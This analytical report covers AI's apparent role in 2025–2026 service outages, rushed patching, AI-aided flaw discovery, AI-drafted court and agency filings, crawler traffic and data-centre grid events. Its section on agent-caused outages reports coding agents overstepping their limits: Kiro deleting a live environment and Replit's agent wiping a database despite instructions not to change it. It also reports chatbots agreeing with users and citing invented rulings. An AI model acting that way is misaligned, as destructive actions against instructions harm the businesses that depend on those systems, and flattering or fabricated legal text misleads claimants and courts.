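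JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware systems and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the disruption to a software release that morning. JPMorgan's explanation is much less detailed than Microsoft's. In its statement, quoted in The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*, the bank did not say what the release was for or whether programmers had used AI to write or test it. That omission is not evidence that AI was involved. If it were, almost every software bug would count as a disputed AI incident. As far as the evidence shows, the direct cause was an ordinary fault.

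### How well the early denials held up

Officials and companies denied that AI was to blame before they knew exactly what had gone wrong. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that on 14 November, the day after the ground stop, Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Investigators were still trying to identify the defective equipment, so the lack of evidence could simply mean that nobody had looked far enough. The article also reports Microsoft's early statement that its outage had nothing to do with cyber activity or AI agents.

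Later findings supported both denials. The denials are most convincing for the air traffic failure, because the parties were trying to blame one another. L3Harris would have benefited from an outside cause, such as a hacker or a malfunctioning AI system, but it pointed to routers in its own network. Microsoft sells AI products and its denial rests on its own investigation, but it gave a detailed sequence of events and admitted embarrassing failures in its testing and containment. JPMorgan denied only a cyberattack, and the FBI official's account is consistent with that.

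However, the denials addressed only whether attackers or AI systems had disrupted the services, not whether AI had indirectly made such accidents more likely.

### Rushed patches as an indirect cause

Several security experts and US officials suggested that AI may have contributed to the outages indirectly, through software patching. AI tools help researchers find security flaws faster, so software companies release more patches to fix them. Organisations hurry to install the patches before attackers can exploit the flaws, which leaves less time for testing, and some patches break the systems they were meant to protect. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". In The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026), a Reuters report, experts and officials call patching a likely major factor in the recent disruptions,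 though the report also describes the causes as still unclear.

The number of repairs has risen. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft had addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. That ratio is so high partly because November 2025 was a quiet month, with only about 60 flaws. October's count rose roughly eightfold, from about 170 to about 1,400. Microsoft combines many repairs into one monthly update, so the number of installations has not grown in proportion to the number of flaws, but each update contains far more changes that could go wrong.

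If the chance of failure per repair stays the same, more repairs will cause more outages. Suppose each repair has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious outage. The chance of at least one in a month is about 0.6% with 60 repairs and about 11% with 1,200. Less testing would raise it further. This makes the explanation plausible, but the real chance of failure per repair could be much lower than the invented figure, and companies may test a large update more carefully than a small one.

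The claim about testing has the least support. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". This is informed opinion, but he gave no failure rates comparing rushed patches with others. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, made the more modest claim that AI was helping companies find ten times more vulnerabilities and that some patches cause problems when companies install them on a large scale.

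Organisations may not need to rush most patches. The security company VulnCheck counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited. If defenders could tell which flaws attackers would use, they could patch those at once and test the other patches properly. But they can only partly predict this, and some attacks go unnoticed. Waiting also gives attackers time, as an emergency in October showed.

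### The PHP2Shell emergency

PHP, a programming language, runs around 70% of websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). When PHP runs out of memory, it stops its current task and runs a clean-up routine, which can treat half-built data as finished. An attacker who puts the right data there can run commands on the server without logging in. Security researchers called two such flaws, and the method of exploiting them, PHP2Shell.

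AI had a substantial part in the discovery. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* credits researchers at the security companies Wiz and Calif and a team at the AI company OpenAI, while Tom's Hardware credits OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not considered it urgent. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Wiz as saying that turning the problem into a working attack had required steps close to the limit of what human researchers could do, and that leading AI models had made this much easier.

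Technical details of the PHP vulnerabilities leaked on 20 October, and the maintainers released emergency patches the next day, a day earlier than planned. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they could not repair them immediately. Many had no easy repair, because 73% of PHP installations online were running versions that were no longer actively supported. PHP is widely used, but the organisation responsible for it had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

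IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, which cites the World Economic Forum, lists banking, airline, telecommunications and government services, Wikipedia and parts of the BBC among those affected. It is less clear how many attackers succeeded. One security company reported several break-ins soon after the leak, but Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* later described an intrusion on a decoy server as the first confirmed success.

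PHP2Shell is the best evidence that AI-assisted discovery of flaws can disrupt services, though not in the way the patching explanation describes. The reports emphasise the emergency response, including the need to take systems offline, rather than patches that broke them. The mechanism deserves the grade "observed" because there is good evidence that AI helped find the exploitable flaws, and the emergency affected real services. The scale of the disruption is uncertain because these reports do not count the hours of lost service or the people affected. Finding the flaws may also have prevented worse harm, because an attacker could have found them first and kept them secret.

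### Does patching explain the November outages?

The explanation applies to an outage only if the software change that preceded it was a security fix, AI helped create the need for that fix, and haste or the number of fixes contributed to the failure. The table compares the reported causes of several outages from October and November 2026 with the first of these conditions.

| Outage | Reported trigger | Was it a security patch? |
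|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, London, 20 October | Power problem at a data centre | No |
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | Defect in a fix from July, exposed by heavy load | Not established |
| US air traffic, 13 November | Installation of a new router | No |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software release that morning | Not established |
| National Security Agency, November | Scheduled maintenance | Not established |
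| Apple, November | Internal update | Not established |

The air traffic failure is clearly not an example of an outage caused by urgent work on a flaw that AI found. L3Harris was replacing equipment twenty years past its intended retirement date, and nobody has suggested that an AI discovery made the work urgent. The Google Cloud failure, which disrupted British banking apps and court video systems, is not an example either.

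Microsoft is the most interesting case because a repair did cause the failure. Lamanna said only that the company had prepared the fix specifically for its gateway servers. It is unclear from his explanation and the press accounts of the final report whether the fix closed a security hole, or whether AI found the problem. Microsoft ruled out AI tools, but that may refer only to what happened in November. The history of the fix is evidence against haste as the cause, since Microsoft introduced it over several weeks and it had been running for months before the outage. The company also tested it, although with the wrong traffic and hardware.

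JPMorgan's release caused trouble on the day the bank installed it, which is as consistent with any other faulty release as with a rushed patch. The evidence about Apple and the National Security Agency is no more specific. The patching explanation is therefore "disputed" for these outages and Microsoft's. The evidence Entrepreneur gives does not support its claim that AI is to blame for the wave of outages. AI may be increasing the background rate of failures even if it caused none of these, but showing that would require records of how often security patches caused outages before and after the recent surge.

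### Outages in which an AI agent made the change

The best-documented outage involving an AI agent that changed a live system led to a dispute over the cause, though attribution should be easier in such cases because engineers can check what the agent did. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let a coding agent called Kiro change a system. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays their account and Amazon's reply.

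Amazon called the cause "user error" and said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It said that the involvement of AI was a coincidence and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also stressed that the outage affected only one tool, which customers use to examine their cloud spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China.

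Both sides could be factually right. Loose permissions made the deletion possible, and by the employees' account the agent chose to carry it out. A human engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but Amazon's argument does not show that one would have. The employees also said that neither this change nor one in an earlier incident had needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. Amazon later made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw a weakness in how its engineers used these tools. The grade for this incident is "disputed", mainly because Amazon, which has the best access to the evidence, denies that AI was the cause, though it does not deny that AI was involved.

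The earlier incident involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools, and Amazon said it had not affected any customer-facing AWS service. A senior employee called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable". In *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, Jacobs contrasts the two outages with an AWS failure in October 2025 that lasted 15 hours and disrupted major applications, including ChatGPT. That failure was only two hours longer than the Kiro outage but affected far more people.

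Other reported cases are smaller still. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin said that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database despite instructions not to make changes. He later recovered the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. The article wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product, so its details deserve some caution. Cases like these support the grade "observed" for agents destroying data that a business relies on, but only at the scale of a single customer or company.

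AI may also have contributed to larger failures. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had held an engineering meeting after AI-related outages. Marcus, in *A spate of outages, including incidents tied to the use of AI*, treats the report as confirmation of his earlier warnings that AI-written code would be hard to maintain. He also cites a test by Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba in which AI coding agents did badly at maintaining software over long periods, though he concedes that some newer systems did better. But he does not say how long or how widespread Amazon's outages were, so his account does not show that an agent has caused disruption on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage.

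Small failures may be common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a report in which four in five organisations had outages caused by AI code. The figure measures how many organisations had outages, not how often or how badly their services failed. It also does not show that AI-written code is worse than human-written code, which causes outages too. A fair study would compare the number of serious failures per thousand changes of similar difficulty written by AI and by humans. Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it also reportedly wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Even if AI-written changes fail no more often than human ones, outages could become more frequent because developers can make more changes.

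## AI-written submissions to courts, agencies and other institutions

A benefits claimant in Germany can now upload a letter from the job centre to a chatbot, ask whether she could sue, and receive a finished court application within minutes. People use the same tools for complaints to regulators, objections to property valuations and comments on planning proposals. Many institutions that have to read these texts say they are receiving more of them, or much longer ones. A court rarely knows how a claimant wrote a letter, so the evidence about AI's role comes from officials' impressions, the timing of the surges and the style of the writing.

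### A search of 12 countries

The widest survey of the problem comes from Schmitz and colleagues. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that AI agents cause and that strains the service. To look for it, they divided the public's dealings with government into 13 areas, such as health, taxation and public consultations, and searched each area in 12 countries. A language model with web access named 2,288 services that might be experiencing a surge. Models then researched nearly all of these in up to five rounds, and a person made the final decision on each. A service entered the dataset only if it met three criteria:

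- AI could plausibly make requests cheaper in some specific way, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- An official statement or another good source showed a matching change in demand.
- The government or a reputable outside source publicly attributed that change to AI.

Fewer than 4% of the candidate cases passed, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them (69%). In the other 26, only outside sources, such as news outlets, blamed AI. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, more than any other area.

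Requests became longer or more complicated in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%). Both changes occurred in 42 cases, only the first in 34, and only the second in eight. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

In 87% of the cases, people used language models to produce legally sophisticated text with little effort. Schmitz and colleagues offer two explanations. First, AI's ability to write is more mature and accessible than, say, its ability to navigate a government website. Second, officials can recognise AI's style in a long letter, whereas a form with short boxes looks much the same whoever fills it in. If the second explanation is right, the dataset misses surges at services that use such forms.

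The study cannot show how common flooding is, because it collected only positive cases and did not sample services at random. It also cannot settle whether AI caused the surges, since some predate ChatGPT and only 25 of the cases come with yearly figures. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI is not the cause, officials and outside observers in many countries must have made independent mistakes. But the agreement among these people is partly a product of selection, because a service could enter the dataset only if someone had blamed AI for its surge. Officials in different countries also read similar news about AI, so their judgments may not be independent. The use of AI to write to public services deserves the grade "observed", but AI's share of the increase in demand is still disputed.

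Some cases rest on weak evidence. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, in which people ask officials to release documents, and cited a wave of AI-generated requests. Opponents in parliament called its changes undemocratic. A government may have its own reasons for wanting fewer requests, so its claim is weak evidence without a count of how many came from AI.

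In Japan, the authorities blocked comments on the national energy plan from some internet addresses and dismissed responses in batches. Both measures seem to have worked. A public consultation is easier to protect than a court because officials can deal with a thousand similar comments together, while each claimant in court is entitled to a decision.

### German social courts

National figures suggest that the 55% rise at some German social courts, which Schmitz and colleagues describe as a rise in caseload, probably refers only to urgent applications. Claimants file these to get a provisional ruling when they cannot wait for their main suit, which often takes more than a year. WNOZ's *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen* reports that the number of social court suits across Germany rose by 10% in 2025, to more than 263,500, while urgent proceedings rose by 47%, to almost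 40,000. Together, they grew by about 14%.

Local figures follow the same pattern. The table adds figures from Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of one large court, and the more recent figures for Lower Saxony from Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026). Each change is relative to the same period a year earlier.

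| Courts | Period | Urgent applications | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Germany | 2025 | +47% | +10% |
| Duisburg | 2025 | +53% | +10% |
| Lower Saxony | First half of 2026 | +106% | +21% |

Several details point to AI. In Duisburg, the jump came in the second half of 2025, many of the applicants had no lawyer, and judges regularly found invented rulings in the submissions. The court considers AI largely responsible. Lioba Huss, vice-president of the higher social court for Lower Saxony and Bremen, also attributes most of the increase there to AI. Julia Pfeffer, a judge in Hesse whom WNOZ quotes, says that AI often seems to recommend an urgent application even when it has little chance of succeeding legally. That would explain why urgent applications have grown so much faster than suits.

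The courts' reports also mention other causes. In Duisburg, a change in how a regional authority approves assistants for children in daycare led to a series of disputes, most of them urgent. In *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026), the president of Hesse's higher social court attributes the increase in cases to the strained economy and the rising cost of living. He blames AI mainly for longer submissions.

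Reduced staffing also adds to judges' workload. At Sozialgericht Duisburg, the number of new cases rose by 13% from 2024 to 2025, while judges' total working time fell by about 6%, so new cases per full-time judge rose by 21%.

Despite the recent surge, social courts in two German states received fewer cases in 2025 than in 2018. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, they received 66,308 suits in 2025, 9% more than in 2024 but 26% fewer than in 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Hesse's social courts received 20,330 cases of all kinds in 2025, compared with 27,879 in 2018. Health insurance cases there had more than doubled within a year in 2018, an increase that chatbots cannot have caused.

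Nobody has measured how much of the current rise in court cases is due to AI. Bindra reports in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* that AI-written claims have noticeably increased but that their share cannot be quantified exactly. When members of parliament asked whether other branches of the courts were seeing more AI-written pleadings, the federal government replied that it knew people used AI for this purpose but had no concrete findings about a current increase (Bundestag, 2026). AI is a likely cause of much of the rise in urgent applications, given the timing, the lack of lawyers and the citation of invented rulings. The evidence is weaker for the smaller rise in ordinary suits.

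### People without lawyers in US federal courts

US federal courts allow a better test, because researchers can read the complaints and follow each case to its end. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3% of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards. They filed an average of 4,152 cases per quarter before the release and 6,423 after it, a rise of 55%, while the number of cases with lawyers fell by 3%.

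Cohen-Sasson then used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. The share had been almost flat for years, but after the release it began to climb by about three percentage points a year, with no clear jump at the release itself. The climb remained after adjusting for the pandemic. Gradual adoption of the technology could explain it, but so could any other pressure that built up after 2022.

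The share of cases without a lawyer rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights, hardly changed in intellectual property, and fell in immigration and Social Security. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the stakes and technical difficulty of a case may affect whether people file alone. Since the share fell in Social Security cases, what happened in Germany's social courts may not happen elsewhere.

#### Looking for AI in the text

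To see whether AI contributed to the rise, Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers. The complaints came from the two categories with the largest increases, civil rights cases and a mixed group called "other statutory" cases. Cohen-Sasson ranked every complaint on three features of AI prose (sentences of similar length, words that AI uses unusually often, and a varied vocabulary) and flagged those with an average rank above the 75th percentile.

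Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that the measure also flags. That left 13.9% of the complaints that plaintiffs drafted freely after ChatGPT's release, and 4.3% of those on the courts' standard forms, which have less room for free writing. Neither figure applies to federal complaints as a whole.

Four checks support the measure:

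- The flagged share rose in step with the number of ChatGPT users and with Google searches for "AI".
- All three features moved in the expected direction after the release.
- Complaints that scored high on all three features at once became more common, rising from 2.1% to 8.3%. That was 2.6 times as many as chance would produce, compared with 1.3 times before.
- Stricter and looser thresholds still gave an increase, of between 10.3% and 15.4%.

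The check on features appearing together is the most persuasive, because a general drift in how people write would be less likely to make all three appear in the same documents. The comparison with ChatGPT users is weak, since almost any two quantities that rise steadily for three years will correlate. None of the checks used complaints whose authors had said whether they used AI, so the measure's error rate is unknown.

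Another method gives a similar result. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that the researchers Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 1% of the documents from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026.

These shares are too small to explain the whole surge. Since ChatGPT's release, people without lawyers have filed 2,271 more cases per quarter than before, an increase equal to 35% of their current total. Even if nobody behind the 13.9% would have sued without AI, that would explain less than half of the increase. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of cases. The text measure also misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

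#### Results in court

The flagged complaints looked more professional, typically citing 37% more legal sources per thousand words than other freely drafted complaints from the same period. But they did no better in court. Among the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61% of the flagged ones and 54% of the others, and flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered.

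Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments in flagged cases and 8.4% in the others. But flagged cases produced only 47 clear judgments, about three of them wins for the plaintiff, which is too few to show whether AI improves or worsens the chance of winning. Many recent cases are still open, so those that end quickly are over-represented in the results.

Cohen-Sasson considers several reasons why better-looking complaints might fail more often, but the data cannot distinguish between them. AI may supply citations without the specific facts that a court needs. Cheaper drafting may bring in weaker cases, as the cost-of-filing model predicts. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could make a poor claim seem strong to someone without legal training.

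### Peer reviews and security reports

Institutions outside government have similar problems. Scientific conferences depend on researchers to review one another's papers, usually without pay. Pangram analysed about 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and classified 21% as entirely AI-generated. The company sells the detector, so it has an interest in the result. The problem at ICLR differs from that of the courts because a conference needs these reviews, and AI may have helped reviewers meet their deadlines. But authors can no longer assume that an expert read their work.

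The free software project curl, which makes a program for transferring data over the internet, had a problem more like the courts'. It paid people who reported security flaws in the program until the end of January 2026, when lead developer Daniel Stenberg stopped the payments because the project was getting so many poor reports, many of them written with AI. He said that fewer than one in twenty of the reports in 2025 described a real flaw. A small team still had to check the rest. It could not ignore all AI-assisted reports, because AI also finds real flaws, as it did in PHP.

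### Access to justice

A surge in claims can mean that more people are getting what they are legally entitled to. taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026) reports that Christine Fuchsloch, president of Germany's Federal Social Court, told a newspaper it was partly a success that AI had made it easier to go to court. Social law pays lawyers badly, and she described a claimant who had asked 25 lawyers for help and found none. According to the question in the Bundestag document, Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers for social law and 11,314 for employment law. In Duisburg, people also use AI to overcome language barriers.

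The American data offer some support for this view. The plaintiff had not appeared earlier in the sample in 79% of the flagged cases and 70% of the others, so habitual litigants do not account for most AI use. But the poorest plaintiffs do not seem to be the main beneficiaries. Among people without lawyers, the share whose court fees were waived fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release. Cohen-Sasson also points out that if more people file, more can win even if the success rate stays the same.

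It is hard to say how many of the extra German claims are justified. Hesse's justice minister, Christian Heinz, calls the success rate of AI-written urgent applications "extremely low", according to taz's *Justizministerkonferenz in Hamburg*. The published statistics cover all claimants, whether or not they used AI. In Hesse, claimants won at least part of their case in 16% of the suits that judges decided in 2025. That rate understates how often suing helps, because judges decided only 22% of suits, and many of the others ended in a settlement, a concession by the authority or a withdrawal. Sozialgericht Duisburg reports on outcomes more broadly and counts a third of suits as full or partial successes.

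Judges have to deal with urgent applications first, so weak ones delay ordinary suits, including those of people with good cases. Fuchsloch adds that applicants who lose tend to be angry with the court rather than with the chatbot that encouraged them, and then ask the chatbot what to do next.

### Fees, limits and other responses

In 56% of the 84 cases, governments explicitly responded to the surge. Many of their measures were small or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues counted three main types of response, shown here with examples from the dataset and the people each type is likely to burden.

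| Response | Cases | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for staff | 21 (25%) | Detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil | The agency, and honest applicants whom a tool wrongly suspects |
| Fees, limits and other obstacles | 14 (17%) | Blocking internet addresses in Japan | People who need the service, especially poorer ones |
| Redesign of the service | 13 (15%) | A service for checking case numbers in South Korea | Taxpayers, who pay before there is any benefit |

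Governments can also make a successful request less valuable, for instance by cutting a benefit. This works no matter how good AI becomes, but it takes money from people whether or not they used AI. The curl project did something similar when it stopped paying for reports.

#### Fees

The German dispute over court fees shows how hard the choice can be. Most claimants in the social courts pay no court fees and do not have to pay the other side's lawyers if they lose. The presidents of the higher social courts have proposed charging €15 for each urgent application, to make people consider whether they need one. At a conference in November 2026, the states' justice ministers could not agree on the charge, because it might also deter justified applications. A working group is due to make proposals by February, and the federal parliament would have to pass any change.

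In Deutschlandfunk's *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026), the welfare association VdK opposes the fee and calls instead for more staff and better technology in the courts.

VdK has a point, because a flat fee discourages claims over small sums, however strong they are, and €15 matters most to people who are disputing the money they live on. Refunding the fee to successful applicants would shift more of the cost to people with weak claims, but everyone would still have to pay up front. In some countries, charging people to apply for welfare is illegal. A fee also doesn't shorten the applications that people still submit.

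#### Limits and identity checks

A page limit would shorten AI-written submissions. Holger Lange of VdK suggests one in Bindra's report and notes that the European Court of Human Rights already has such limits. A limit would exclude few people, since a chatbot can shorten a text as easily as lengthen it. Judges would still have to check short applications for invented rulings, and the number of applications might not fall.

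Identity checks let an agency limit how many requests each person makes, which helps against organised campaigns that submit thousands. They would help the German courts much less, where the problem is mainly that many real people each have a claim. Puzzles meant to distinguish humans from software, an older barrier, are no longer reliable.

In the Netherlands, many objections to property valuations came through firms that earned a fee from them. The country adopted a narrower remedy, a reform that stopped these firms from collecting fees on certain requests. Owners can still object, but the firms have less reason to file in bulk.

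#### AI tools and redesign

The AI tools in the dataset mostly handle a single step, such as sorting public comments by the opinions they express. The German state of Baden-Württemberg is developing one that would structure and summarise long submissions for judges, with trials in selected social courts planned for 2027. A human judge must still decide each case. Such a tool can save reading time, but a summary may leave out the one relevant fact in a hundred pages, which would harm the claimant.

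Redesigning the filing process could reduce the work without making access harder. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, proposes a simple online procedure to guide people through filing a suit or an urgent application. Having people enter their rent, their income and the date of the decision would give judges the facts that AI-written texts often lack. However, large reforms of government services can take years and may need new laws, so a government that starts during a surge of submissions will probably resort to fees or limits first.

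### How much strain there is so far

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the effects have been moderate. They found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but less strain than earlier mass-comment campaigns caused. They consider a collapse of services unlikely, but base this forecast on how governments contained earlier surges, because the study did not measure whether the responses in its own dataset worked.

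The 2025 figures on delay mostly support this conclusion. In Duisburg, the average suit took 13.65 months, down from 14.8 the year before. In Hesse, it took 20.7 months, up from 20, though urgent cases took less time. These averages cover only finished cases, so a growing backlog would take time to affect them.

The figures for 2026 are more worrying. Hessisches Landessozialgericht reports that Hesse's social courts received 6,138 cases in the first quarter, 46% more than a year earlier. If cases kept arriving at that rate for a year and the courts completed as many as in 2025, their backlog would grow by about 4,700 cases, or 18%. They completed 25,802 cases in 2019, which would be enough to keep up, but judges may now need longer for each one. Anna Gallina, Hamburg's justice senator, told taz that urgent applications now arrive with 80 pages where one or two would have been enough, and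 that judges have to read them closely because some of the content is sound.

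## Measured load on networks and power grids, and reliance on AI services

Load on websites and power grids is easier to measure than the number of court claims written by chatbots, which courts can mostly only guess. Servers log requests, and grid operators record demand every few seconds. These records show how large the load is, but not always how much of it comes from AI. For example, electricity meter readings do not show whether a data centre is training AI models or storing photographs.

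### Crawlers and public websites

AI companies gather text and images with crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. Chatbots that can search the web also fetch pages to answer users' questions. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published detailed figures on this traffic in 2025. EMARKETER's *Web crawlers are draining Wikipedia’s resources and infrastructure capacity* reports that the bandwidth for downloading multimedia files had grown by 50% since January 2024.

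Wikimedia's engineers also examined the sources of its most expensive requests, those that reach its main data centres. Most of the visitors making them did not run the small programs (JavaScript) embedded in a page, as ordinary browsers do. Bots generated at least 65% of the expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views, according to the foundation's account in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. On those figures, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a human's.

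The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* describes two main data centres and five smaller ones that keep copies of pages. People tend to read the same popular articles, so they can often be served a nearby copy. Crawlers visit everything, including obscure pages with no nearby copy, which the main data centres have to supply.

The 65% covers all bots, including search engine bots, so AI's share must be smaller. But the method misses bots that imitate a browser well. In October 2025, Wikimedia reported that a surge of apparently human visitors that spring had been mostly bots built to evade detection.

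Crawlers have mainly brought Wikipedia higher costs and more work. The Signpost describes "constant disruption" for the engineers, who block crawlers before readers notice a problem. The closest thing to a loss of service came in December 2024, when former US president Jimmy Carter died and many people watched a long video of one of his debates. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Human viewers caused that spike in traffic, but Wikimedia says crawlers had already used up much of the spare capacity.

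Smaller sites have less spare capacity to absorb crawler traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it more than $5,000. Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that AI crawlers were causing dozens of brief outages a week. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025), Michael Weinberg surveyed 43 museums, libraries and archives. Of the 39 that had seen traffic rise, 27 blamed AI bots. Some learned of the problem only when their online collections went down. Institutions with a problem were probably more likely to answer, so the survey cannot show how common such failures are.

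AI bots still made only about 4% of requests for web pages in 2025, according to the network company Cloudflare, roughly the same share as Google's main crawler alone. That figure is an average across Cloudflare's customers and doesn't show the bursts of requests that bring down small sites. Brief outages of small public sites count as "observed" where operators identified the crawler, and as "disputed" where they inferred from the timing that a crawler was responsible. The Wikimedia figures show extra cost but no outage.

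### How data centres leave the grid together

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand from data centres in northern Virginia suddenly disappeared from the grid. That is about as much as a large nuclear power station produces. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reconstructed the event from grid recordings and discussions with the data centres' owners. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives the following sequence:

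1. A lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a power line and caused a short circuit. Protective switches cut the line off within 42 milliseconds, as they should.
2. The switches then reconnected the line automatically several times, in case the fault had been temporary. It was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds, and voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.
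3. Backup systems in the data centres took over during the dips. Battery systems usually return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But many data centres also count the dips, and after a set number, typically three within a minute, they stay on backup power until someone switches them back by hand.
4. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.
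5. Power stations were now producing electricity for customers who had gone. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz (Hz) to 60.047 Hz. Voltage also rose, because less power was flowing through the lines, until operators disconnected equipment that props it up.

Apart from the arrester, everything worked as designed. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the repeated reconnection of the line and the counting of dips, both of which were protective measures. This resembles the accidents Perrow described, in which individually harmless parts combine in a way nobody planned for. Many of the data centres also used similar settings, so they behaved alike and shared a weakness even though they had no common supplier.

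Nobody lost power, and NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a level that threatened reliability. Frequency returned to normal in about four minutes. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* counts 60 data centres in the event, but its headline is more alarming than NERC's findings support.

#### The larger event of July 2026

A similar loss followed in the same area on 17 February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid there and in all or part of a dozen other states, puts the loss at about 1,500 MW. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

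The largest such event PJM has experienced came on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW left. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents preliminary findings alongside those of Dominion, the local utility. The apparent cause was a set of badly tightened bolts, which let a connection overheat until a conductor pulled free. Within 24 seconds of the line's disconnection, data centres using 2,970 MW had switched to backup power. Their departure pushed the voltage up, and about a minute later the high voltage drove away another 1,099 MW. (The two waves add up to slightly more than the total, perhaps because some of the first group had already returned.)

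The first loss caused the second, so this was a small cascade. It stopped there because some voltage-raising equipment disconnected automatically and operators switched on other equipment to lower the voltage. Dominion's area had lost 22% of its demand in a minute, but PJM's whole grid had lost less than 4%. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes (the standard allows 30), and the data centres returned within half an hour.

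The loss was about two and a half times as large as in 2024, and frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, about twice as far above normal but still a small deviation. Voltage seems to have been the more pressing problem, because it spread the disturbance from one group of data centres to another. PJM describes no significant effect on reliability but warns that such spikes can damage equipment or set off further disturbances. An uncontrolled return of thousands of megawatts of demand at once could also cause trouble.

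#### What operators can predict, and what they can require

Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they had not planned for the sudden loss of this much demand. NERC (2026) notes that existing planning studies did not predict these events. In September 2025, NERC asked the companies that run the grid how they were handling large computing sites. The answers covered 33,282 MW of operating data centres. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that the companies' models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance. This does not mean that 77% would disconnect.

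NERC issued its highest level of alert on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions", including collecting the backup settings of each data centre, installing recorders and setting up direct communication between control rooms and data centres. Companies had to report what they were doing, but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

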